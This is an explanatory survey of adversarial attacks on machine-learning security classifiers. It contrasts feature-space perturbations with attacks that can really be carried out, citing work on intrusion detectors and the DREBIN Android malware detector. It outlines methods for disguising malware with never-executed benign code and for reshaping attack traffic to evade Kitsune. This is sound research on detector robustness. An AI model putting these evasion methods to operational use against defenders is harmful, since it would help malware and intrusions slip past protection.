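# Feature-Space and Problem-Space Attacks on Security Classifiers: Why Model-Generated Inputs May Not Match Attacks That Can Be Carried Out

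## What are feature space and problem space?

A security classifier is a program that labels objects as benign or malicious. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) does this for network traffic, a malware detector does it for programs, and similar tools exist for PDF files and other documents. Many of them use machine learning. Usually, separate software first measures the object and records the measurements as a vector (a list of numbers), and the model computes a label from that vector. The problem space consists of the real objects, such as packet sequences, programs, and files. The feature space consists of the vectors, including some that no real object would produce.

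Attackers work in the problem space, where they send packets or distribute programs. Researchers who test how well a classifier withstands attack often work in the feature space, because changing numbers is quick and mathematical methods for it already exist. How much they can infer about real attacks from such a test depends on how the changed numbers correspond to actual packets or programs.

### From packets to a label

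A connection between a laptop and a web server consists of packets, small units of data that travel in both directions. A capture program can store these packets in a PCAP file. In an invented example of a short connection, the laptop sends three packets of 60, 60 and 480 bytes, and the server answers with two of 60 and 1,340 bytes, all within half a second.

The next step turns these packets into a flow, a summary of everything the two machines exchanged in the connection. One common tool is CICFlowMeter, which its makers describe on the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page. It labels the direction of the first packet "forward" and the other direction "backward". Under TCP, a protocol with an explicit closing step, a flow usually ends when a packet closes the connection. UDP has no such step, so its flows end after a timeout that the user chooses. The tool then writes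 one row of a table, which contains more than 80 statistics about the flow but not the contents of the packets. For the connection above, the row would include 5 packets, 2,000 bytes, a duration of 0.5 seconds, a rate of 4,000 bytes per second and a mean forward packet size of 200 bytes.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used four detectors to label such rows. Zaro took CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled traffic recorded over five days, and removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 82 numbers per flow. Each detector converts these numbers into a score and labels the flow an attack if the score passes a threshold. Zaro set the threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of the attack flows from families they had trained on. Zaro treats this result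 as an upper bound because nearly identical flows from one attack session could land in both the training and the test data.

The designer chooses what to measure. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) avoid most summary statistics and record the size, timing, flags and direction of the first few packets, filling the empty places with zeros when a flow is shorter. With these features, the same five packets would yield a quite different vector.

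### From an app to a label

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2017) describes a malware detector for Android phones, first presented at a conference in 2014. DREBIN examines an app without running it. It reads the manifest, a file that lists the hardware and permissions the app requests, and disassembles the code. It collects four sets of text strings from each source, including the requested permissions, the network addresses in the code and the calls to sensitive operating system functions (API calls).

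The eight sets held roughly 545,000 different strings across the apps that Arp and colleagues studied. DREBIN represents each app as a vector with one position per string, which holds a 1 if the app contains the string and a 0 if it does not. For example, an app that sends premium-rate text messages has a 1 at the position for the permission SEND_SMS and another at the position for telephony hardware. Training assigns a weight to every string. To label a new app, DREBIN adds up the weights of the strings it found and calls the app malicious if the sum exceeds a threshold. In an evaluation with 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, it detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

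### The feature map

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) provides one notation for both pipelines. A feature map φ converts a real object z into a vector x = φ(z), and a classifier g assigns that vector a label g(x). CICFlowMeter and Zaro's cleaning steps together form one feature map, and DREBIN's table of strings is another.

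Pierazzi and colleagues note that in most security settings φ is neither one-to-one nor onto, so different programs can share a vector and some vectors correspond to no program. In DREBIN, an app that calls the function for sending a text message once gets the same 1 for that feature as an app that calls it in a hundred places. DREBIN also lists the permissions an app uses as a subset of those it requests, so no app has a 1 for using SEND_SMS and a 0 for requesting it.

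A vector is realisable if an attacker could produce it with a working attack, using only changes they are able to make. This is stricter than requiring that some object has that vector. A flashlight app has a vector, for example, but a fraudster whose app works by sending text messages may be unable to give it the same vector and still have it send the messages.

### Evasion, the perturbation ball and PGD

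In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious object until a trained model labels it benign, without tampering with the training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) presented a simple evasion method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* and used it to evade detectors of malicious PDF files.

An attacker can search for an evasion in either space. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the feature values x such that g(x + δ) is "benign". In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a change T to the object z itself such that g(φ(T(z))) is "benign" and T(z) still carries out its malicious function. The problem-space search is much harder to automate, partly because modifying a real object also changes features the attacker didn't target, called side-effect features.

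A feature-space attack needs a limit on δ, because otherwise it could replace the attack's vector with a benign one. The usual limit is a perturbation ball, the set of all vectors within a distance ε of x. Under ℓ∞ distance, each number in the vector can change by at most ε, independently of the others, so the "ball" is shaped like a box.

The standard way of searching it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work on image classifiers. It repeats one update:

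xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the true label y, and θ denotes the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each feature raises the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by a step α in that direction. The projection Π then pulls any feature that has moved further than ε back to the edge of the box. After a number of rounds, the search ends at a vector in the box where the model does badly, though not necessarily the worst one.

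In Zaro's experiment on traffic, the attack could change 42 of the 82 features. These were features that a sender can influence, such as the sizes and timing of its own packets. Zaro fixed the rest, such as the server's replies. The box is defined on a rescaled logarithmic axis, so ε sets the factor by which a feature can grow or shrink. For the median feature, that factor is about 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.5. If the mean packet size of 200 bytes in the earlier example behaved like the median feature, it could range from about 105 to about 380 bytes at ε = 0.2. Ten steps of PGD, with full access to a small convolutional neural network, lowered the network's detection of known attacks to 97.0% at ε = 0.2 and to 22.0% at ε = 0.5. Zaro regards ε = 0.5 as a stress test and too large for a realistic attacker.

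Adversarial training uses the same search for defence. At each step the trainer runs PGD on the training examples and adjusts the model to classify the results correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as choosing θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all permitted changes δ. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) ran eight attacks against fifteen detection models on traffic flow records. An adversarially trained combination of models cut the average share of successful evasions from 0.41 to 0.03. Both figures are measured on altered records, so they apply to real traffic only to the extent that those records are realisable.

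PGD can miss a misclassified vector. A verifier tries to prove that a trained model meets a specification, which is a formal statement that every input in some region must receive a given output. It tries to prove this for the whole region at once. If the model doesn't meet the specification, the verifier can return a counterexample, an input in the region that receives the wrong output.

### Why images are different

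Many of these methods were developed for images, where there is almost no gap between feature space and problem space. A digital image's features are its pixel values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change one pixel without changing the others. After running PGD on a photograph, the attacker can round the resulting values and save them as a viewable image. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, call the distinction between the spaces irrelevant for computer vision, where feature extraction is reversible.

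Mądry and colleagues also had a reason for using the ball for images. They wanted the permitted changes to capture visual similarity, so that a person would see the same thing before and after. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, an attacker who wants a forged bank logo to fool both a spam filter and the recipient has to keep the change small.

Neither of these conveniences carries over to traffic and software. Suppose PGD lowers the five-packet flow's rate from 4,000 to 2,000 bytes per second but leaves the total at 2,000 bytes and the duration at half a second. No sequence of packets can have these three values, because the rate is the total divided by the duration. Windows programs present an equivalent difficulty. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that existing methods readily produce "adversarial features", but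 that it is hard to find a file with those features that keeps its format, still runs and still does its damage.

A malware author also has little reason to keep the change small. As Gimenez and colleagues point out, the victim never looks at the program's bytes, so a heavily altered file serves the attacker as well as a lightly altered one, as long as it works. The ℓ∞ ball makes no sense for DREBIN's vectors of zeros and ones, because the ball around an app contains no other app's vector if ε is below 1 and every app's vector if ε is 1.

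### Two errors

A feature-space test can go wrong where the perturbation ball and the set of realisable vectors do not overlap. It can include inputs in the ball that no attacker can produce, which may make a detector look weaker than it is. It can also miss inputs outside the ball that an attacker can produce, which may make the detector look stronger than it is. A single robustness score can contain both errors, and one cannot tell from the score alone which is larger.

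Zaro measured how common unreachable inputs are by checking eight of the fixed identities that CICFlowMeter's features obey, such as the one linking rate, total and duration. All clean test flows satisfied them. Averaged over the identities, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke an identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the method and ε, even though Zaro had already rounded whole-number features and kept every minimum below its mean and maximum. Verifiers run into the same problem. Flood and colleagues give the example of a specification for benign traffic that fails because the model labels flows of negative duration malicious.

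It is less clear how much this distorts the results. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) takes it as established that unconstrained changes to features can overstate the practical risk of evasion. Yet when Zaro recomputed the dependent features after every step, so that all eight identities held, the attacks did not become systematically weaker. Under a query-based attack at ε = 0.5, the convolutional network detected 20.7% of the repaired flows and 18.7% of the unrepaired ones, a difference well within the noise. So a test on impossible vectors can still give roughly the right detection rate, though a flow that satisfies all eight identities may still match no real packet sequence. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, 2026) describes similar experiments and cautiously presents the altered flows as evidence about the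 model, without claiming that each one is traffic somebody could send.

Detectors can do much worse on attacks outside the ball. Flood and colleagues observe that attacks with the same purpose can have very different flow statistics, so there is little reason to expect them to lie close together. Zaro retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, and then tested it on that family. A transformer-based detector that had caught at least 94.6% of altered known attacks at ε up to 0.2 caught on average only 22.8% of the flows from a family left out of its training. XGBoost, a detector built from decision trees, caught 40.2%. Searching the ball more thoroughly would not have exposed XGBoost's weakness, because an exact solver had already shown that almost none of the sampled flows could evade it through any permitted change at ε = 0.2.

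However, a missing family is a different attack, not a known attack altered to evade detection. Zaro's figures therefore show that real malicious traffic lies outside the tested region and that these detectors often miss it, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could move a particular flow there.

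## Why can an input that fools the model be impossible to produce?

Some of the vectors that PGD finds do not correspond to any possible traffic. Others correspond to traffic that the attacker cannot send or that would no longer do any harm. A small invented flow shows most of these obstacles.

### Four packets

Suppose a connection consists of four packets of 60, 60, 1,000 and 60 bytes. The feature map records the number of packets, their total size, their mean size and the standard deviation of their sizes (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). The total is 1,180 bytes, the mean is 295 and the standard deviation is 407.0. A feature-space attack then finds that the model would label the connection benign if the mean were 320 and the other features were unchanged.

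No four packets fit that description, because four packets with a mean of 320 bytes total 1,280 bytes, and the vector still lists a total of 1,180. The attacker can raise the mean to 320 by adding 100 bytes of padding to one of the 60-byte packets, but this also raises the total to 1,280 and lowers the standard deviation to 394.7. The feature-space attack tested a different vector, so its result doesn't show whether the model would label this one benign.

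The attacker has other ways of reaching the same mean:

| Change to the packets | Sizes | Total | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 60, 1,000, 60 | 1,180 | 295 | 407.0 |
| Pad a small packet by 100 | 60, 160, 1,000, 60 | 1,280 | 320 | 394.7 |
| Pad the large packet by 100 | 60, 60, 1,100, 60 | 1,280 | 320 | 450.3 |
| Pad a small packet by 77 and the large one by 23 | 60, 137, 1,023, 60 | 1,280 | 320 | 407.1 |
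| Add a fifth packet of 420 | 60, 60, 1,000, 60, 420 | 1,600 | 320 | 367.5 |

The attacker can bring the standard deviation almost back to its original value by dividing the padding between two packets, but has no way to restore the total. Adding a fifth packet moves the total further from its original value and also changes the packet count and probably the duration.

Pierazzi and colleagues write the vector of a modified object as x + δ + η. δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η, the side-effect feature vector, contains all the other feature changes. In the second row of the table, δ raises the mean by 25, while η raises the total by 100 and lowers the standard deviation by 12.3.

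### Vectors that no object has

No flow can produce the vector with a mean of 320 and a total of 1,180, because its features depend on one another. Other vectors are impossible because of a single value, such as 4.3 packets or a largest packet of 999.6 bytes. The detectors in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) use 30 features, one of which is an integer code for the protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP). A value between two codes represents no protocol. Another feature is the flow's identifier, also converted to an integer, so a small change to it has no meaning. Protocol rules exclude further combinations. A TCP connection ordinarily opens with an exchange of three packets, so a complete connection that delivered data does not consist of only two.

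The feature map also loses information, so no formula can turn a feature vector back into traffic that produces it. In the example, none of the four numbers depends on packet order, so the vector is the same whether the large packet comes first or last. This loss does not make the vector impossible to produce. If anything, it helps the attacker, who can use any of several packet sequences but still has to find one that works.

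Pierazzi and colleagues call this search the inverse feature-mapping problem. If φ is differentiable, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to find how to change the object. With software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker has to try changes to the object and check the resulting vectors.

### What the attacker can change

A feature vector can match a possible input that a particular attacker still cannot produce. Suppose the model would accept a four-packet flow with a total of 1,000 bytes and a mean of 250. Such a flow could exist, since packets of 60, 60, 820 and 60 bytes have these values. But if the third packet in the attacker's current flow is a 1,000-byte reply from the server, the attacker does not write it and cannot cut 180 bytes from it. A different request might bring a shorter reply, but if the reply carries the data the attacker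 came to steal, shortening it may defeat the purpose of the attack.

An attacker can often add to an input but not remove anything from it. Deleting code from a working program may break it, whereas adding code that never runs does no damage. In DREBIN's vectors, adding code can change a 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0. In network traffic, however, an addition can lower some features. If four packets total 1,180 bytes, adding a 60-byte packet raises the total to 1,240 but lowers the mean from 295 to 248. A test that doesn't allow any feature to fall would exclude this kind of change, which is one of the easiest for an attacker to make.

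The modified attack must also still work, which is hard to determine from flow statistics. The exploit succeeds if the receiving program ignores the 100 bytes of filler, but fails if the program rejects requests with trailing bytes. The attacker's own packets have the same sizes in both cases, so a feature map that discards their contents cannot distinguish them.

### How much of a perturbation ball is realisable

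Dependence between features sharply limits which points in the perturbation ball real traffic can produce. Take three continuous features: the mean packet size m in bytes, the rate b in bytes per second and the rate p in packets per second. They always satisfy m = b/p. If four packets totaling 1,180 bytes take half a second, b is 2,360, p is 8 and m is 295.

Now let each feature vary independently within its own limits, as the ℓ∞ ball does, with m free to move by up to ε in either direction. Pick any permitted values of b and p. The permitted values of m form a line of length 2ε, and only one point on that line, b/p, belongs to real traffic. A point has length zero. To get the volume of the realisable part of the box, one adds up these lengths over all values of b and p:

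volume = ∫∫ length{ m : |m − 295| ≤ ε and m = b/p } db dp = ∫∫ 0 db dp = 0

A vector drawn at random from the box has probability zero of being realisable, however small ε is, because realisable vectors must lie on the surface m = b/p, which has zero volume.

Software rounds its numbers, so the check should allow a tolerance τ. The surface then becomes a slab of thickness 2τ, which fills at most τ/ε of the box. If the mean can change by up to 25 bytes in either direction and the tolerance is half a byte, no more than 2% of the box passes this check. Each additional independent equation reduces the share further.

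Although the surface has zero volume, it contains the original flow and every flow that an attacker can reach within the ball. The region where the model errs may also intersect the surface. The volume argument explains why nearly all unrepaired outputs of a feature-space attack should break an identity, because nothing in a PGD step keeps the result on the surface. It does not settle whether a nearby realisable flow would fool the model just as well. In Zaro's experiment with eight such identities, putting the altered flows back on the surface hardly changed the detection rates.

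### Does a small bound keep traffic valid?

Some recent papers assume that limiting the change to each feature keeps the traffic valid. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) train a detector on 42 features per flow from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled traffic. They limit the change in each feature to ε and write that this maintains "the semantic validity of network traffic".

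This reasoning suits photographs but fails for traffic, as the four packets show. Nasir and colleagues standardise their features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation across the dataset. A bound of ε = 0.1 then lets each feature move by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 100 bytes for the mean packet size, 20,000 bytes for the total and 5 packets for the count.

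At ε = 0.1, the mean can rise from 295 to 305 while the total stays at 1,180, but four packets with a mean of 305 add up to 1,220. At ε = 0.01, the mean can still rise to 296, which requires a total of 1,184, so a smaller ε reduces the contradiction without removing it. The total can also change by 2,000 bytes at ε = 0.1. That is small compared with the large downloads in the dataset but larger than this entire flow, so the total can fall from 1,180 to −820.

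The ε-ball contains flows with a negative number of bytes. It also allows the packet count to change by only half a packet, so it excludes the flow with five packets, even though an attacker can easily send a fifth packet. A smaller ε would still exclude that flow, and an ε large enough to include it would also admit more impossible vectors.

Raj and colleagues are more careful. They acknowledge that a change in normalised feature space may not correspond to any flow that could exist, but regard changes up to ε = 0.1 as modest adjustments to timing, sizes or counts that an attacker could plausibly make. This is often true of a single feature, since an attacker can slightly delay or pad a packet. However, the attack changes all the features together, and their values must be consistent with each other. The paper also contradicts itself by elsewhere describing ε = 0.1 as an aggressive attack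 that significantly alters the flow.

Raj and colleagues tested three detectors on more than 1.2 million flows from a network of household and similar devices. The most accurate was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. At ε = 0.01 its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points from 99.98%, while a neural network kept 95.5%. Raj and colleagues attribute the fall to the trees' splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, so a tiny change can send a flow down another branch.

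An attacker may be able to exploit a threshold on a feature such as packet timing. But if the threshold is just above zero on a feature that real flows either lack or have in whole units, the altered value may be one that no real traffic has. Overall accuracy combines both cases, so comparing the two detectors shows how sensitive they are to small numerical changes but is much weaker evidence of which is harder to evade.

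### Conditions on a real attack

In the problem-space attack described by Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to an object z, and the result must meet four conditions instead of a distance bound.

The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. For traffic, an attacker might be able to pad or delay their own packets or send extra ones. The changes must also preserve the object's semantics, so modified malware must still do its damage. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat an object z and its transformed version T(z) as equivalent if they produce the same result on every test in a suite. This condition can be checked, but it misses any change in behavior that the tests don't cover.

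The attack must also be robust to preprocessing. A defender may clean an object before classifying it, for instance by deleting code that never runs. Cleaning should leave the modified object unchanged, or A(T(z)) = T(z), where A is the cleaning step. Pierazzi and colleagues criticize an attack by Grosse and colleagues because it only added entries to an Android app's manifest, and a defender could find and remove permissions that the code never uses. Finally, the object must be plausible, meaning that an analyst who inspects it would take it for a genuine program or file. Judging plausibility usually requires a human.

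Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, keep this scheme but list "absent artifacts" instead of the earlier version's robustness to preprocessing.

Together the four conditions make up the problem-space constraints Γ. They determine a set of feature-space constraints Ω, such as "this feature may rise but not fall". Some parts of Γ have no counterpart in Ω, because the features do not record what they refer to. With f as the malicious score minus the benign score, the attacker's task is to choose T so as to

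minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), where T(z) satisfies Γ

The attack succeeds if f falls below zero. Choosing δ is the easy part because the gradient gives the direction. The side effects η do not follow the gradient and may raise or lower the score. For example, adding a function call to a program also requires valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on, and each of these may add features of its own. The same addition can also have different side effects depending on where it is made. In the four-packet flow, 100 bytes of padding lower the standard deviation by 12.3 if they go into a small packet and raise it by 43.3 if they go into the large one.

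How much the side effects η matter depends on how far past the decision boundary the attacker's input is. If a feature-space search has already found the lowest f that Ω permits, no realisable version can have a lower f, and side effects usually raise it. If the search stopped just past the boundary, side effects could undo the evasion or strengthen it.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare eleven attacks from different fields in these terms. The attacks on images, audio and text have no side effects, and an attack on PDF files has almost none. An attack on JavaScript and two on Android apps that transplant code do have side effects. One attack on Windows programs has none because the model reads the raw bytes and the attacker appends bytes to the end of the file, so the appended bytes are exactly the features that change. However, a defender could strip redundant bytes before classification,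 so an attack without side effects can still fail another condition.

### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues connect problem space and feature space. The first states that a problem-space attack on z exists only if a feature-space attack exists under Ω. The proof starts with a valid sequence T that fools the model and changes the original vector x by δ = φ(T(z)) − x. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, δ satisfies Ω, and since the model mislabels x + δ, δ is a successful feature-space attack.

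Finding no attack in feature space rules out a real attack only if Ω includes every feature change that a valid attack could cause. An ℓ∞ ball around the four-packet flow does not meet this requirement if it excludes the change caused by adding a fifth packet, so a failed search inside the ball does not rule out an attack that adds one. A failed run of PGD is even weaker evidence, because PGD does not search the whole ball.

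The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if a feature-space attack exists under Ω and if, for every change δ that Ω permits, the attacker knows a valid transformation that produces exactly x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues require this for every permitted δ, not only the one that fools the model, because the attacker may not know the transformation that leads to one particular vector. Their proof builds the attack one feature at a time, using transformations that each change a single feature by any amount and leave the rest alone. Pixels can be changed this way, but the features of the four-packet flow can't, because any change to its packets that alters the mean also alters another feature.

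For most security classifiers, a feature-space attack exists but the sufficient condition fails, so the two theorems don't settle whether a real attack exists. That remains open until somebody builds one. If the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can limit the search to those features.

### Disguising Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues built such an attack against DREBIN and against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of it. Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight, so an attacker must change more features to bring the sum of the weights below the threshold. The attacker in the experiment knows everything about the model, including its weights.

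The attack adds benign code to malicious apps. It starts with the 500 features that count most strongly towards a benign label. For each feature, it finds benign apps that contain it and extracts the relevant code, along with whatever that code needs to be valid, such as the classes it calls and the statements that build its parameters. It collects five pieces of code per feature and inserts each into a nearly empty app to see which features actually appear, so that it can measure side effects before it modifies any malware. It discards pieces that bring in so many features associated with malware that their total score is malicious.

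To disguise an app, the program ranks the pieces by how much they would lower the app's score, counting only features the app doesn't already have. It skips any piece that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android classifies as dangerous. It then adds pieces to the feature vector until the score is low enough, inserts them all into the real app and checks the label again.

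The inserted code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and doesn't interfere with the app's malicious function. An ordinary tool for deleting dead code would remove it if the tool could recognise that the condition is always false. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore derived each condition from a type of logic puzzle that is hard to solve in general. The condition never came out true in 100 million trials.

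The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, taken from a large archive, of which 152,632 were benign and 17,625 malicious. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. A random 66% of the apps were used for training. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM detected 4,108, and the attack targeted only these detected apps. The low-confidence version of the attack only crossed the decision boundary, while the high-confidence version pushed the score well into the range of real benign apps.

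Every app that the program managed to build evaded detection, for both models and at both confidence levels. This 100% success rate excludes apps for which the code-analysis software crashed. Builds without such errors made up 89.5% (low confidence) and 85% (high confidence) of the attempts against DREBIN, and 80.4% and 73.3% of those against Sec-SVM. These percentages better estimate the chance of successfully disguising a given piece of malware. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000.

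Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, with no bearing on what is possible in principle. *DroidBreaker*, a paper on the same kind of attack, is less favourable. It reports that methods that transplant whole benign modules add many side-effect features and often fail when the app is built, and that existing problem-space attacks remain largely impractical. Part of the disagreement is over how reliable an attack must be to count as practical. A criminal with many samples can tolerate a failure rate of one in four, but someone who needs to disguise one particular app may not be able to.

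The evidence that the modified apps still do harm is also indirect. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the apps on an emulator, which shows that they were not completely broken. The conclusion that the malicious code still works is based on the attack's design, in which the added code never runs, rather than on observation. This design also limits the attack to detectors that, like DREBIN, examine code without running it.

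Even so, the experiment undermines distance as a measure of safety. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended. But the apps that evaded it differed little in size and other general statistics from those that evaded plain DREBIN, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps. One inserted piece of code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor guide to the attacker's effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation, which counted features, overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness. Cortellazzi and colleagues again report evading a leading classifier and its hardened version, with 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018.

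### What domain constraints repair

Researchers can keep the speed of a feature-space search and still rule out some impossible vectors by adding domain constraints, rules that every altered vector must obey. Each rule removes a particular class of impossible vectors. Researchers can round counts to whole numbers, forbid negative durations, and fix protocol codes and any features that an attacker does not control. They can also let the search change only some features and recompute the rest from those, for example by calculating a total from the mean and the count.

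Keeping features consistent is harder than a list of equations suggests. Suppose the feature map for the four-packet flow also records the smallest packet, 60 bytes, and the largest, 1,000. A search raises the mean to 320, and the repair step sets the total to 1,280 but leaves the standard deviation at 407.0. The vector passes the obvious checks, because the mean equals the total divided by the count and lies between the smallest and largest packet sizes.

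The vector is still impossible. With one packet of 60 bytes and one of 1,000, the other two must share 220 bytes, and neither can be smaller than 60. If they are equal, at 110 bytes each, the standard deviation is 393.1. If they are as unequal as possible, at 60 and 160, it is 394.7. Every other split gives a value between these two. To exclude the vector, a researcher would need a rule that links five features through an inequality, and a feature map with 80 statistics may need many such rules.

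Some sequence of packets can produce any vector that passes every such rule, but the attacker may not be able to send that sequence. Setting the standard deviation to 394.7 makes the example consistent, and packets of 60, 160, 1,000 and 60 bytes produce it. Whether the attacker can use them depends on facts about the connection that the feature vector does not contain: whether the padded packet is the attacker's own, whether the target tolerates the filler, and whether a device on the way strips it out.

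Constraints can also exclude too much, for example by fixing everything the server sends because the attacker does not control it. Under TCP, the server acknowledges the data it receives, so an extra packet from the attacker will often change the number of packets that come back. The search then leaves out the flow that would actually occur and may include one in which the server does not respond to the extra packet. Once Ω omits changes that an attacker can cause, the first of the two theorems no longer applies, and the absence of a feature-space attack does not rule out a real one.

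If Ω contained exactly the changes that valid attacks can produce, a complete search of the feature space would answer the question, because every vector Ω allowed would correspond to a working attack. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to write such exact constraints for software. They describe an alternative that searches the objects themselves by mutating a file, running the feature map, keeping the mutations that lower the score, and repeating. Xu and colleagues attacked PDF classifiers this way and ran the resulting files in a sandbox to check that the malicious network activity remained. Every vector in such a search comes from an actual file, but the search can find only files that its list of mutations can produce.

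## What happens when adversarial network traffic is actually built?

Anyone can write a PCAP file containing five packets of 60, 60, 1,000, 60 and 420 bytes. If the headers are well formed and the timestamps run forwards, the file is valid and CICFlowMeter will turn it into a row of features. But the file's writer also made up the server's packets. The traffic is deliverable only if the attacker can send their half, the network carries it, and the real server responds roughly as it does in the file. Even then, the traffic may do no harm, for example if the server rejects the request carrying the exploit.

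A researcher who claims to have built adversarial traffic may mean a valid file, traffic that can be delivered, or a working attack. In each case, researchers still need to test evasion separately, because the detector computes features from the packets it receives, and these may differ from the features chosen during the search.

### A target vector first, then the nearest traffic

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was one of the early attempts to turn adversarial feature vectors into packets. Its main target was Kitsune, a detector from 2018, so the results describe an older generation of systems. The attacker sees neither the model nor its output, but has some benign traffic from a network they control. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows which features the detector uses.

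The attack starts in feature space by training two neural networks against each other: a generator that alters malicious vectors and a discriminator that learns to tell the altered vectors from benign ones. The discriminator stands in for the detector, which the attacker can't see. The generator is also penalised for moving far from the original vector, so it learns to produce a vector x′ that looks benign but stays close to the malicious one. x′ does not have to be realisable. Alatawi also used a stand-in model to attack flow records, but the altered record was the end product in that work, whereas Han and colleagues use the altered vector only as a guide.

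They then search for changes to the traffic that bring its features as close as possible to the target:

minimise ‖φ(T(z)) − x′‖ over the permitted changes T

The program may change the time gaps between the attack's packets and insert extra packets that the victim should ignore, but it keeps all the original packets in their original order. Under the looser of two sets of limits, it could add one packet for every two originals and stretch the traffic to five times its duration. It ran a small search of five rounds, moving ten candidates towards the best ones found so far in each round.

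Every candidate in this search is a set of packets, so its features are consistent and its distance from x′ already includes any side effects. However, the search may stop far from x′, and the traffic it finds may still look malicious.

Kitsune uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct benign traffic, and it raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Han and colleagues altered six recorded attacks and counted how far the number of flagged malicious packets fell:

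| Recorded attack | Attacker knows the features | Attacker knows none of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Denial of service through SSDP, a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

In the last row, the average anomaly score fell by more than 99.9%, but Kitsune still flagged about 44% of the packets. The original scores were many orders of magnitude higher than in the other recordings, so many stayed above the threshold even after the reduction. Reporting only the fall in the score would have made this attack look like the most successful of the six.

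The high rates are also partly due to Kitsune itself. Spreading the botnet packets randomly in time, without any search, got 63.3% of them past it. Against a plain neural network that used the same features, the same random delays worked for only 4.7% of packets, while the full attack worked for 45.2%. When Han and colleagues replaced Kitsune's per-packet features with those of CICFlowMeter, the full attack's success rate on the botnet traffic stayed below 41% against five of six models but reached 84.6% against the sixth.

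Han and colleagues also ran the search without the unrealisable vector x′, steering towards ordinary benign vectors instead, and it usually did 10–20% worse. Their explanation is that a target close to the original in feature space can be approached with real packets at little overhead. To test this, they paired each of 10,000 malicious vectors with ten random targets and found a correlation of 0.87 between the distance to the target and the overhead of the changes in packets and time.

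However, they computed the correlation only for pairs in which the traffic covered more than 70% of the distance, so it shows that distance predicts effort when traffic can approach the target. Traffic cannot always approach a nearby target, as was the case for some vectors near the four-packet flow.

### Replaying the altered attacks

Unlike most researchers, Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in a laboratory network. They compared the effect of each attack, the number of malicious actions it performed and the time it took. The altered botnet scan still found eight devices, and the altered port scan still found three open ports. Both made as many probes as the originals.

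The researchers could not measure the effect in the other four recordings. For instance, they did not know the correct password for the password-guessing attack, or enough about the systems that the floods targeted. Their main text nevertheless reports that the effect was unchanged "in all cases". This is a reasonable inference for password guessing, because the altered traffic still contained all 60 guesses.

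It is much less safe for floods, where the harm depends on volume. The distributed flood's bandwidth dropped from 107 to 68 megabits per second, and the SSDP flood lost 39% of its bandwidth. Han and colleagues accept these losses because they fall within the attacker's budget. Whether the weakened floods would still bring down a server depends on the server's spare capacity. The scans and the password guessing took longer instead, with the port scan going from 6.6 to 26.9 seconds.

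The evasion rates come from traffic altered offline, while the replay recorded effects and timing. Separate measurements therefore provide good evidence that the altered traffic evades detection and some evidence that it still works. Han and colleagues call the attack offline and propose carrying it out by replaying altered recordings. That suits a scan, whose probes an attacker can fix in advance, better than an attack that has to react to the server's answers.

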